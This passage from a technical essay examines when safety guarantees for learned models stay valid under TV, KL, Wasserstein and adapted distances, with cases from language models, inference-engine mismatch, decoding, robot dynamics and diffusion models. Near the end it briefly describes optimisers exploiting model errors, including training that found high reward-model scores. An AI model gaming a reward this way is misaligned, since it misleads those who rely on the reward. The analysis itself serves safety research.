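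As with the coin model that improved at every toss, shrinking errors help only if they shrink fast enough. Here the sum of the errors must be finite, not just the sum of their squares. If the probability of entering the trap at step $m$ is $0.0001/m^2$, the probability of ever entering it is less than 0.00017. If the probability at step $m$ is $0.0001/\sqrt m$, the system is certain to enter the trap eventually.

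Small displacements add up in a similar way. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel, 2020) gives an example in which one system starts at 0 and stays there, while another moves by $1/n$ at every step. The cost at each step is the distance from 0, up to a maximum of 1. The two systems differ by $1/n$ per step in Wasserstein distance, yet the long-run average cost is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, whatever $n$ is. Discounting removes this discontinuity, as it did for the system whose state doubles at every step.

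Kara and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost becomes continuous under weak convergence of the dynamics if the influence of the system's past also fades at a uniform rate (and some regularity conditions hold). To see why this helps, suppose each step first shrinks the distance from 0 by a tenth and then adds $1/n$. The drift now levels off at $10/n$, and the average cost tends to 0 as $n$ grows. A system with a trap can't satisfy such a condition in general, because if it can also stay safe forever, where it starts matters for all time.

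### Relative errors and absolute errors

A different measure of error makes eternal guarantees continuous without any forgetting. Suppose that a machine finishes its job with probability $p$ at each step, enters a trap with probability $r$, and otherwise carries on. The probability that it ends in the trap is

$$\frac{r}{p+r}.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $r=10^{-6}$, the probability of the trap is about 0.001. An absolute error of 0.0001 in $r$ raises it to 0.09. But if the true values of $p$ and $r$ are each within 1% of the assumed ones, the probability can rise by only about 2% of its value, however long the job takes. If $r$ is zero, a relative error leaves it at zero.

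Chatterjee defines the ratio distance between two systems as the largest factor by which any of their transition probabilities differ, minus 1. It is infinite if a transition is possible in one system and impossible in the other. For systems with $|S|$ states and a ratio distance of $\rho$, Chatterjee proves that the values differ by at most

$$(1+\rho)^{2|S|}-1.$$

The value here is the highest probability with which a player can achieve a goal against an opponent, where the goal may depend on which states recur forever. The theorem also covers a single agent or no agent. It generalises a 2003 result by the game theorist Eilon Solan.

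The machine illustrates why the number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. Its probability of being trapped is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, both with nonnegative coefficients. Freidlin and Wentzell's formula gives the same form for any finite system, with polynomials of degree at most $|S|$. Multiplying every transition probability by a factor between $1/(1+\rho)$ and $1+\rho$ therefore changes each polynomial by a factor of at most $(1+\rho)^{|S|}$, and their ratio by at most $(1+\rho)^{2|S|}$. Chatterjee first proves the bound for discounted goals. Because it doesn't depend on the discount factors, it also holds in the limit as they tend to 1.

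With ten states and a relative error of 0.1%, the values differ by at most 0.02. With a thousand states and the same error, the bound exceeds 6, so a large system needs far greater accuracy.

An absolute error $d$ bounds the relative error only if the two systems allow the same transitions. If the rarest possible transition has probability $\eta$ and $d<\eta$, the ratio distance is at most $d/(\eta-d)$. (Chatterjee's paper gives $d/\eta$, which is slightly too small, but the difference doesn't matter as $d$ goes to 0.) With ten states and $\eta=10^{-6}$, guaranteeing that the value changes by less than 0.01 requires an absolute error below about $5\times10^{-10}$. The guarantee is continuous in absolute error if and only if the set of zero-probability transitions is fixed.

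Chatterjee argues that this assumption is often realistic, because engineers usually know which variables a step can change and are unsure only about the probabilities. That is plausible for a circuit or a communication protocol, but much less so for a robot in a building its designers have never seen. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relies on the same assumption to show that an agent's long-run average reward is continuous when an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. If the adversary can't create or remove transitions, it can't change where the agent could get stuck.

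These results concern the best achievable value, not the performance of a policy optimised for the wrong probabilities. For turn-based games, Chatterjee also proves that an optimal strategy that uses neither memory nor randomness stays nearly optimal in every close enough system with the same transitions. With ten states, $\eta=0.001$ and a tolerated loss of 0.01, "close enough" means an absolute error of at most $1.2\times10^{-7}$. For games with simultaneous moves, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) describes it as an open question whether players can choose near-optimal strategies that remain good across all nearby games.

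### When information arrives

A model can also be wrong about when an agent learns something. Consider two processes with two steps each.

- In the revealing process, the first step is 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, and the second step is 1 or −1 with the same sign as the first.
- In the silent process, the first step is always 0, and the second step is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

If we measure the distance between two runs by adding the distances at each step, the processes are 0.01 apart in $W_1$, because we can pair runs that have the same second step. Suppose an agent sees the first step and then decides whether to accept the second step as its payoff. In the revealing process, the agent accepts only when the payoff is 1, so its expected payoff is 1/2. In the silent process, the agent learns nothing from the first step, and its expected payoff is 0 whatever it does. If we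 replace 0.01 with smaller and smaller numbers, $W_1$ goes to zero but the expected payoffs stay at 1/2 and 0.

In a safety case, the payoff −1 could represent an accident, and declining could represent the operators halting the system. In the revealing process, they always get a warning and halt in time. If the world follows the silent process, they get no warning, and half of the runs they allow to continue end in an accident. Kara and Yüksel's lost-message example shows much the same failure within a single step.

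The adapted Wasserstein distance removes this loophole. Like $W_1$, it looks for the cheapest way to pair the runs of two processes, but the pairing has to respect time. At every step, given one process's history so far, its future must not influence the other process's history. The condition applies in both directions, and a pairing that satisfies it is called bicausal. With $x_t$ and $y_t$ for the steps of the two processes,

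$$\mathcal{AW}_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\text{bicausal }\gamma}\mathbb{E}_\gamma\Big[\sum_t d(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

The pairing that gives the small distance in the example breaks this rule, because it makes the revealing process's first step depend on the silent process's second step.

We compute the adapted distance by working backwards from the second step. Suppose the revealing process starts with 0.01, so its second step will be 1. The silent process's second step is still 1 or −1 with equal probability. However we pair the two, their second steps are 0 apart half the time and 2 apart the other half, which averages 1. Starting with −0.01 gives the same result. The first steps are 0.01 apart, so the adapted distance is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01.

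If the adapted distance between $P$ and $Q$ is small, this decision has nearly the same value in both. Suppose an agent facing $Q$ knows a good rule for $P$. After seeing the first step of $Q$, the agent can draw a matching first step of $P$ at random from the pairing and follow the rule. This is possible because the draw doesn't depend on the future of $Q$. The payoffs in the two processes then differ by at most $\mathcal{AW}_1(P,Q)$ on average. The same argument works with $P$ and $Q$ swapped, so the best achievable payoffs also differ by at most this amount.

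*All Adapted Topologies Are Equal* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) considers optimal stopping problems, in which an agent watches a process over a fixed number of steps and chooses when to stop, at a cost that depends only on what it has seen so far. The costs are bounded and vary continuously with the observations. The paper proves that, if the ground metric is also bounded, the topology of the adapted Wasserstein distance (its notion of which sequences converge) is the coarsest one that makes the optimal cost continuous in every such problem. Any sequence that converges in another distance with this property must therefore also converge in adapted Wasserstein distance.

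The same theorem shows that several older ideas from economics and probability theory lead to this topology. For example, the economist Martin Hellwig compared processes by the joint distribution of the history so far and the forecast of the future based on that history. After one step, the forecast is certain in the revealing process but gives the two outcomes equal probability in the silent one. Shrinking the first step doesn't bring these forecasts any closer.

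When costs are bounded, total variation (TV) is also strict enough, because its bound on expected damage holds for every stopping rule. But it is stricter than necessary. If both processes reveal the sign, but the first step is ±0.01 in one and ±0.02 in the other, their TV distance is 1 even though their adapted Wasserstein distance is only 0.01.

Recorded data can make early observations seem to predict later outcomes better than they do. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues note that, under weak convergence, any process can be approximated by processes that are deterministic after the first step. Sampling can produce such an approximation unintentionally, which leads to the same overfitting as in the earlier example of exact matches. If the first step is a random number between 0 and 1, no two recorded runs share it, so within the sample that number is enough to predict the payoff exactly.

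A companion paper by the same group, *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance* (2019), applies a closely related version of the distance to traders who use a model to plan a hedge against a loss. The size of their positions is limited, and the loss varies smoothly with prices. If a trader learns the true model and adjusts the plan, the expected shortfall exceeds the one computed from the original model by at most a constant times the adapted distance between the two models. If the trader keeps the original plan, the bound has an additional term that grows with how sharply the plan reacts to small changes in price.

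## Which distance matches the errors that learned models make?

Language models and models of physical systems make different errors. A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so its errors are in the probabilities it gives to texts, including a little probability for texts that nobody would write. TV and the likelihood ratio describe these errors better than the Wasserstein distance does. The Wasserstein distance is better for a learned model of a robot arm, which mostly predicts positions slightly to one side of the true ones. But training often reduces a different distance from the one a guarantee requires.

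### What a language model's average KL hides

Training a language model minimises its log loss on human text, and with it the KL divergence of the text's true distribution $P$ from the model's distribution $Q$. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show how much this average can hide. They define the coverage profile, which for every number $N\ge1$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\Vert Q)=\Pr_{y\sim P}\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\ge N\right].$$

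The coverage profile is the probability that the model underestimates the probability of a real text by a factor of $N$ or more. It describes the tail of the log-ratio, while KL is the mean.

Chen and colleagues use the profile to predict whether the best of $N$ sampled answers will be good, since $N$ samples will probably miss an answer that the model underrates more than $N$-fold. The profile also gives a safety bound. Split a harmful event $A$ into the texts that the model underrates by less than a factor of $N$ and all the others. Then

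$$P(A)\le N\cdot Q(A)+\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\Vert Q).$$

This is a likelihood-ratio bound that may fail with a small probability, like the bound that Gaussian noise provides in differential privacy. Suppose the model gives a harm $A$ probability $Q(A)=10^{-6}$, and gives 0.1% of real texts probabilities at least 100 times too low. The true probability of $A$ is then at most $0.0001+0.001=0.0011$. Nearly all of this total is the 0.001 from the coverage profile, so lowering $Q(A)$ would barely improve the bound.

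A small KL divergence limits the coverage profile, but only weakly:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\Vert Q)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)}{\ln N-1}\quad\text{for }N>e.$$

To prove this, write $r$ for the ratio $P/Q$. The average of $1/r$ under $P$ is at most 1, so the KL divergence is at least the average of $\ln r+1/r-1$. That expression is never negative, and it is at least $\ln N-1$ whenever $r\ge N$. A model with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 10 nats over a 1,000-token text. At that total, the bound allows the model to give up to 78% of real texts a probability at least a million times too low.

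The truth is often much better than this, because KL grows with the length of the text even when the coverage profile doesn't. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the training data. Each token of the right answer is fully determined, but the model gives it only probability 1/2, which adds 0.69 nats per token to the KL divergence on that prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the KL divergence is 0.007 nats for answers of 100 tokens and 6.9 nats for answers of 100,000. The share of underrated answers is one in 10,000 in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that when one simple family of language models is trained on $n$ texts of $H$ tokens, the KL divergence for some data distributions is at least $H/4n$ with probability at least 1/4. In a low-dimensional family of the same type, the coverage profile depends on the length only through logarithms.

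KL can even be infinite while the coverage profile is tiny. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a coin's bias by counting. Suppose heads stands for an accident with probability 0.0005, and the model learns from 1,000 observations. With probability 0.61 the data contain no accident, so the model gives accidents probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite. The coverage profile is then 0.0005 for every $N$. The safety bound becomes $P(A)\le0+0.0005$, which equals the true probability, but the team can't know this number from its data, because a thousand observations without an accident are still fairly likely if the true probability is 0.002.

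Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task whose true distribution they knew. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but the coverage profile sometimes got worse. Across saved versions of a model, KL and coverage predicted the success of best-of-$N$ sampling about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$. The final KL grew in proportion to problem length, while the final coverage profile did not change.

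The main theorem assumes that the true distribution is one the model could represent. When it isn't, the model can make a systematic error at every token, and these errors can accumulate. For example, if a model treats the coin with bias 0.501 as fair, then after ten million tosses there is a more than 99% chance that it gives the resulting sequence at most a hundredth of its true probability. Chen and colleagues have weaker results for cases where the assumption fails. For natural text, the coverage profile can't be measured directly because nobody knows the true probability of a sentence.

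### Errors on rare texts

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) used an artificial language so that they could calculate the true probability of every sentence. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. Then they trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

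The new models underrated the test sentences, most of all the rare ones. Some underrating was bound to happen, because the average log-ratio over true sentences is the KL divergence, which is never negative. More importantly, the missing probability went to heavily scrambled sentences, which the models overrated. LeBrun and colleagues made these by applying up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions to the test sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underrating at first, but then progress levelled off.

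So these models made a reweighting error on rare, well-formed sentences, and they also wrongly gave some probability to nonsense. The experiment measured ratios for single sentences, so we can't tell from it how often a model would write nonsense. The experiment is also old and used small models.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested much larger models for a related fault. They compared a model's log loss on human text with the entropy of its own text, which measures how uncertain it is about each next token. The two would be equal for a perfect model. In four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters, the entropy rose above the log loss and kept rising as the text got longer. On encyclopedia articles and stories, it rose almost as fast in large models as in small ones. By the fitted trend, slowing the rise tenfold would take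 around ten billion times as much data or more. On computer code, the rise was noticeably slower in larger models.

Cao and colleagues suggest that a model derails when it writes a token it saw only once in training. In their simplified setting, token frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, and the probability of writing such a token falls like $m^{1/\alpha-1}$ after $m$ training tokens. For $\alpha=1.5$, which they measured for code, a thousand times more data cuts this probability tenfold. For $\alpha=1.1$, close to their measurements for text, the same increase only halves it.

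The drift matters because training measures KL on human text, but a deployed model continues its own text. If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on the TV distance between whole texts after 200 tokens. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers the entropy but introduces a different error in the probabilities. It worsens the log loss, and Cao and colleagues found that the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

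Ordinary testing won't find errors in very small probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that random samples can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, because the output will almost certainly never appear in either case. A model could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten billion and still pass these tests.

### The same weights on two engines

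A language model's distribution also depends on the software that runs it. In reinforcement learning, one program (the inference engine) usually generates the answers, and another (the training engine) computes the updates. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures this error and isolates its effects. In training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average difference in log-probability between the training and inference engines was small, but the largest differences came close to 1, which means the probabilities differed by a factor of nearly 2.7. In one sentence from a larger model, the engines disagreed about which token was most likely. The researchers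 built an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit. With a standard inference engine, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280, and then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matched engine, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

In another run, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps while the KL estimates stayed almost flat. Those estimates compared the updated model with its previous version using only the training engine's probabilities, so they couldn't reflect the disagreement between the training and inference engines. The KL estimates did rise in a variant of the method that used the inference engine's probabilities for the previous version. A small KL divergence is thus reassuring only if it is computed between the two distributions whose difference matters.

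Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, examine mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, and the resulting difference then spreads through all later layers. Let $p$ be the training engine's probability for a sampled token and $q$ the inference engine's. Yu and colleagues measure the displacement of the log-odds,

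$$\epsilon=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\frac pq=p+(1-p)\,e^{\epsilon}.$$

The second formula shows how confidence hides a disagreement. With $\epsilon=5$, the ratio $p/q$ is about 2.5 if $p=0.99$ and about 147 if $p=0.01$.

In a trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^{\epsilon}$ had a mean of 7.07 and a mean square of 9.2 million. The quantity that determines the ratio, $(1-p)e^{\epsilon}$, had a mean of 0.16 and a mean square of 22.9, because confident predictions make $1-p$ small. A model without expert routing showed no heavy tail.

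The average chi-squared divergence between the engines' next-token distributions equals the mean of $(p/q)^2$ minus 1, so these figures give a value between about 22 and 23. A few extreme tokens are enough to produce a value this large. If the training engine made one token in a million 4,700 times as likely as the inference engine did, and all others very slightly less likely, the chi-squared divergence would be about 22, but the TV distance would be only 0.005 and the KL divergence 0.035 nats. Because a few tokens can have such a large effect, an estimate of the mean of $(p/q)^2$ from sampled tokens is fragile.

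Both studies are about keeping training stable, and neither tests a safety guarantee. But the same arithmetic would apply if a team tested a model on one engine and deployed it on another. Suppose that, in tests on the inference engine, a harmful token has a probability of one in a million at some point in the text. If the mean square ratio there is 24, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows the token a probability of up to $\sqrt{24\times10^{-6}}$, about 0.005, on the training engine. This is the worst case, since the large disagreements need not fall on harmful tokens.

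The training and inference engines can also run different versions of the weights, because many systems update the inference engine only occasionally. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this lag from the rounding error. The rounding error stayed roughly constant during training, but the lag grew because each biased update increased the next lag. They measured the damage as the KL divergence from normal training, divided by the divergence between two normal runs. After 40 steps without correction, this ratio for a small model was about 13 with a low-precision inference engine and 345 with an outdated one.

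Reweighting the samples by the likelihood ratio helped until the chi-squared divergence exceeded 1, the point at which the effective sample size falls below half the actual one. Li and colleagues also saw training collapses that had not shown up in the KL divergence measured on the inference engine's texts. That divergence is an average over those texts, so it contains little information about texts that only the updated model would write.

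### Decoding rules that remove small probabilities

Many systems deliberately change a model's distribution before they sample from it. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) describes the common rules. At each step, top-$k$ keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-$p$ keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The system then sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those of the kept tokens so that they add up to 1.

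Suppose a decoding rule keeps tokens whose total probability under the model is 0.9. The decoded distribution is then at a total variation (TV) distance of 0.1 from the model's, and no token becomes more than 1.11 times as likely. The KL divergence of the decoded distribution from the model's is 0.105 nats, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because the model gives positive probability to tokens that the rule excludes.

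People often use tokens that common decoding rules exclude. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted the tokens that those rules would have excluded.

| Decoding rule | Share of human tokens ruled out |
|---|---|
| Top-$k$, 10 tokens | 18.1% |
| Top-$k$, 50 tokens | 8.1% |
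| Top-$p$, 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-$p$, 0.95 | 3.9% |

If truncation excluded 8% of human tokens independently, only about one in 4,000 human passages of 100 tokens could still be generated. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that the exclusions may not be independent, so the real share could be quite different. Truncated samples are still a poor basis for predicting what people will write, because a harm that never appears in them could be common in reality.

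Truncating a system's own output removes every harmful token with a small enough probability, but it doesn't remove harmful texts made of likely tokens. For example, a harmful answer of 20 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about one in a million. Top-$p$ at 0.9 keeps all of these tokens if each is the most likely one at its step. If it also removes nearly a tenth of the probability at every step, the answer becomes about eight times as likely.

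### Learned models of motion

A model that predicts an object's position can be slightly wrong about every outcome and still be very good. Suppose a robot arm's true position is normally distributed, and a learned dynamics model gets the spread right but the mean wrong by 1 millimetre.

| Standard deviation of the true position | TV | KL in nats | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no randomness) | 1 | infinite | 1 mm |
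| 0.1 mm | 0.9999994 | 50 | 1 mm |
| 1 mm | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 mm |
| 10 mm | 0.04 | 0.005 | 1 mm |

The prediction is equally far off in every row, yet KL ranges from 0.005 to infinity. TV and KL measure how easily an observer could tell the two distributions apart, which depends on the noise. A team that compares dynamics models by KL may therefore rank an accurate model of a precise arm below a less accurate model of a noisier one. $W_1$ is the better measure for a guarantee on expected wear or energy use, because these vary smoothly with position.

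Over several steps, the $W_1$ error depends on what the real system does to small differences. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most $L$, and the model adds an error of at most $e$ per step. After $n$ steps the $W_1$ error is at most

$$e\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{n-1}).$$

With $e=1$ millimetre and 50 steps, this is about 10 millimetres for $L=0.9$, 50 millimetres for $L=1$ and 1.16 metres for $L=1.1$.

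When objects come into contact, there may be no finite $L$ that bounds how much an error can grow in one step. If a ball comes to rest 1 millimetre from the edge of a table, a model that is 2 millimetres off may predict that it falls to the floor. The $W_1$ error then grows from 2 millimetres to about a metre in one step. Robots and vehicles do much of their damage through contact, so a small one-step $W_1$ error is least informative in the situations that matter most for a safety guarantee.

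### Diffusion models and thin surfaces

Diffusion models generate images, video and molecules. To train one, a designer adds increasing amounts of random noise to the data, and a network learns the score, the gradient of the noisy data's log density. The score points towards regions where data are more common. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the learned score.

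Realistic data usually fill only a small part of the space that contains them. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, but most points in that space look like static. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. Such a surface has zero volume, so a model that spreads its probability smoothly over the whole space assigns the surface probability zero. De Bortoli (2022), in *Convergence of denoising diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, points out that TV is then 1 and KL infinite, however close the model's samples are to the surface.

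De Bortoli therefore proves a bound in $W_1$. It holds for any data in a bounded region, including a finite set of points. The score becomes infinitely steep as the noise vanishes, so the model stops a short time $\varepsilon$ before the end and leaves a little noise in the sample. Up to a constant, the $W_1$ distance from the data is then at most

$$\frac{e^{\kappa/\varepsilon}}{\varepsilon^2}\big(M+\sqrt\delta\big)+e^{\kappa/\varepsilon}e^{-T/\bar\beta}+\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

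Here $M$ is the error of the learned score, $\delta$ limits the step size, $T$ is the length of the noising process, and $\bar\beta$ describes its speed. The number $\kappa$ grows with the square of the data's diameter. The last term is the displacement caused by the leftover noise.

This bound makes the model continuous in $W_1$, because the distance tends to zero if the errors go to zero before $\varepsilon$ does. However, its constants require very small errors. With diameter 1 and $\bar\beta=1$, $\kappa$ is 1. To bring the whole bound down to a chosen accuracy, De Bortoli's corollary sets $\varepsilon$ to at most about 0.001, which requires a score error below $10^{-450}$. A second theorem replaces the exponential with a power of $1/\varepsilon$, but it assumes a limit on how sharply the score changes from point to point.

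Other results use KL and TV. In *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) explain that convergence proofs bound the distance between the final distributions by the KL divergence between the whole paths that lead to them. *Linear Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) derives a KL error proportional to $d/K$, where $d$ is the dimension of the surface the data lie on and $K$ is the number of steps. De Bortoli's argument implies that if a model spreads its samples smoothly, a finite KL error can only be measured against a slightly noised version of the data.

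Such a result is still useful, because the two distances combine. Let $P_\varepsilon$ be the noised data and $Q$ the model. By the triangle inequality,

$$W_1(Q,P)\le\mathrm{diam}\cdot\mathrm{TV}(Q,P_\varepsilon)+W_1(P_\varepsilon,P),$$

provided all the outcomes lie in a bounded region. The model's errors in probability enter through TV, and the displacement from the leftover noise enters through $W_1$. A guarantee on the average of a smooth, bounded harm survives both. The bound doesn't protect the probability of a catastrophe with a sharp boundary.

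The smallest achievable displacement depends on the amount of data. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) derives guarantees in Wasserstein distance and recommends stopping at a time proportional to $n^{-2/d}$ for $n$ samples and dimension $d$. The leftover noise is roughly the square root of that time, or $n^{-1/d}$. Ignoring constants, a million samples in ten dimensions leave noise of about a quarter of a unit.

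A model can reach the surface without getting the distribution right. In *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) prove that, in continuous time and with the most common amount of noise, samples converge to the surface even if the learned score is wrong by almost 50% everywhere. If the time steps shrink by a fixed factor, samples converge for any relative error below 100%. When each step is half as long as the previous one and the score is off by 50%, their bound on the average distance from the surface shrinks by about 11% per step, or a thousandfold in 60 steps. The theorem requires a smooth, closed surface on which the data have no gaps or infinitely dense spots.

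Near the surface, the score mostly points straight back to the closest point on it, so samples still move toward the surface when the score has a moderate error. But the error affects where on the surface they end up. Alieva and colleagues note that diffusion models in practice give some groups of outputs too much or too little weight, which is a reweighting error.

Suppose a diffusion model proposes poses for a robot arm, and every pose on the surface where its data lie respects the joint limits. A guarantee that proposed poses come close to respecting these limits can still hold when the score error is large. A guarantee that the arm reaches towards a person at most once in a million proposals might not, even if all the poses are realistic. The convergence result also applies only in the limit, and De Bortoli remarks that real diffusion models don't reproduce the exact support of their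 data.

### Choosing a ground metric

The Wasserstein distance supports a guarantee only if outcomes that are close in the ground metric do similar amounts of harm. For text, an obvious ground metric is edit distance, the minimum number of characters or tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Deleting one character turns a dose of "1.0 mg" into "10 mg", and inserting "not" can reverse an instruction. Two harmless paraphrases may be dozens of edits apart.

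For text, the Wasserstein bound on the change in expected harm is never tighter than the total variation (TV) bound if a single edit can change harm from one extreme to the other. If harm ranges from 0 to $M$, its Lipschitz constant is then $M$ per edit, so the Wasserstein bound is $M\cdot W_1$. The TV bound is $M\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. Different texts are at least one edit apart, so $W_1$ is at least as large as TV.

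A designer could instead compare texts by meaning, for instance by measuring the distance between the lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to them. The guarantee then depends on that network. If the network places "1.0 mg" close to "10 mg", the same problem returns, and nobody has proved that this never happens.

At one extreme, a designer could define the distance between two outcomes as the difference in the harm they do, $d(x,y)=|h(x)-h(y)|$. This gives any harm functional a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the designer must already know $h$ for every outcome. At the other extreme, a designer who has no idea which outcomes are alike could set the distance between any two different outcomes to 1, which makes $W_1$ exactly the total variation.

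For physical systems, useful ground metrics lie between these extremes. On a two-lane road, a one-metre error sideways can put a car in front of oncoming traffic, while a one-metre error along the lane usually matters much less. A metric that weights sideways errors ten times as heavily fits the harm better than ordinary distance, but it can't remove the jump in harm at the moment of a collision.

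### When an optimiser looks for the errors

All of these distances average over some distribution of outcomes, usually the one that produced the training data. An optimiser changes that distribution and tends to shift it towards outcomes that look better than they are because of the model's errors.

Two dynamics models that predict where a vehicle will end up under a given plan can both have an average error of 0.5 millimetres. Model A is off by 0.5 millimetres for every plan. Model B is exact for all but one plan in 10,000, where it is off by 5 metres because it predicts that the vehicle fits through a gap that is too narrow. Suppose a planner compares 100,000 random plans and chooses the one that looks fastest. With Model A, the error of the chosen plan is still 0.5 millimetres. With Model B, the planner almost certainly finds plans that use the gap, and if these look fastest, it chooses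 one of them. The average error of the chosen plan is then about 5 metres, 10,000 times the average error on the training data.

A likelihood-ratio bound between the policy's plans and the training data limits this effect, since it caps the average error just as it caps expected damage. In theory, a small enough average error also guarantees good performance. Suppose the training data give every outcome a probability of at least $m$. Then an average error of $e$ means that no single error exceeds $e/m$, so an optimiser can gain at most that much. But there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, so for such texts $m$ is at most about $10^{-94}$, and the bound is useful only if $e$ is similarly small.

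Optimisers find errors of this sort without anyone intending it. In the mismatch experiments, the researchers attributed one of the failures to updates that exploited numerical quirks of the training engine and brought no real improvement on the inference engine. When they checked the first ten steps of a run, the updates had moved the probabilities of 17.3% of the sampled tokens in the wrong direction, compared with none with the matched engine. The deliberate attack on a reward model by Zhang and colleagues fits the same pattern, since training found high scores that ordinary sampling had missed.

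A team therefore has to measure a model's errors on the outcomes that the optimised policy produces. That measurement is out of date as soon as the policy changes, as happened with the outdated inference engines. A limit on the largest error over all outcomes would avoid this problem, but for a neural network it is much harder to establish than the average error.

| System | Kind of error | Distances that can stay small | Guarantees at risk |
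|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on human text | Reweighting of rare texts, some probability on nonsense | TV and average KL per token | Likelihood-ratio bounds, limits on very rare harms |
| Language model continuing its own text | Errors that build up with length | KL per token on human text | Any limit on harm in long outputs |
| Same weights on two engines | Rare, large disagreements about single tokens | TV and average log-ratio | Ratio and chi-squared bounds, tests run on the other engine |
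| Truncated decoding | Small probabilities set to zero | TV per token, ratio of decoded to original probability per token | Predictions of what people will write, limits on harmful texts made of likely tokens |
| Dynamics model of a precise machine | Displacement | $W_1$ over short horizons | Limits on collisions and other harms with sharp boundaries |
| Diffusion model of data on a thin surface | Slight displacement off the surface, reweighting along it | Distance from the surface; $W_1$ to the data if the score is accurate | Anything that needs TV or KL to the exact data, limits on rare outputs |
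| Any learned model under an optimiser | Rare, large errors that look attractive | Every average over the training data | Every guarantee that relies on such an average |

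## How can a discontinuous guarantee be made continuous?

Slightly shifting a certain outcome can raise the total variation (TV) distance from 0 to 1 because the original and shifted distributions share no outcomes. Adding the same kind of random noise to both makes them overlap, so a guarantee that is continuous only in TV or KL can then tolerate a small Wasserstein error.

### Gaussian noise

Let $P_s$ and $Q_s$ be the distributions that result from adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every coordinate of an outcome from $P$ or $Q$. Then

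$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s\Vert Q_s)\le\frac{W_2(P,Q)^2}{2s^2},$$

where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance built on squared distances.

To prove this, we start with two single outcomes $x$ and $y$, which the noise turns into Gaussians centred at $x$ and $y$. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) gives a formula for the divergence between shifted Gaussians, which for KL is $|x-y|^2/2s^2$. We then pair the outcomes of $P$ with those of $Q$ so that their average squared distance is $W_2^2$. If both the pair and the noisy outcome are visible, the KL divergence is the average over pairs, $W_2^2/2s^2$. Hiding the pair cannot increase the divergence, and the noisy outcome alone follows $P_s$ or $Q_s$, so the KL divergence between $P_s$ and $Q_s$ is at most $W_2^2/2s^2$.

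With $W_2=0.01$ and $s=0.1$, the KL divergence is at most 0.005 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits TV to 0.05. A direct argument does slightly better. As with the noisy sensors, a shift of $\delta$ changes the noisy distribution by at most $0.4\,\delta/s$ in TV, so averaging over pairs gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_s,Q_s)\le\frac{0.4}{s}\,W_1(P,Q),$$

or 0.04 in this example. After the noise, the probability of any catastrophe therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant in $W_1$, however jagged the boundary of the catastrophe is.

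Adding noise also moves the system. With noise, the guarantee is continuous, but the tank filled exactly to the brim and the slightly fuller one both spill about half the time. To lower the probability of a spill to one in a million, the operator must aim 4.75 standard deviations below the brim, which is about 48 centimetres for $s=10$ centimetres. The total length of the noise also grows with the number of coordinates. In a picture with 10,000 pixels, noise of 0.1 per pixel has a total length of about 10, a thousand times the displacement of 0.01 that it is meant to mask.

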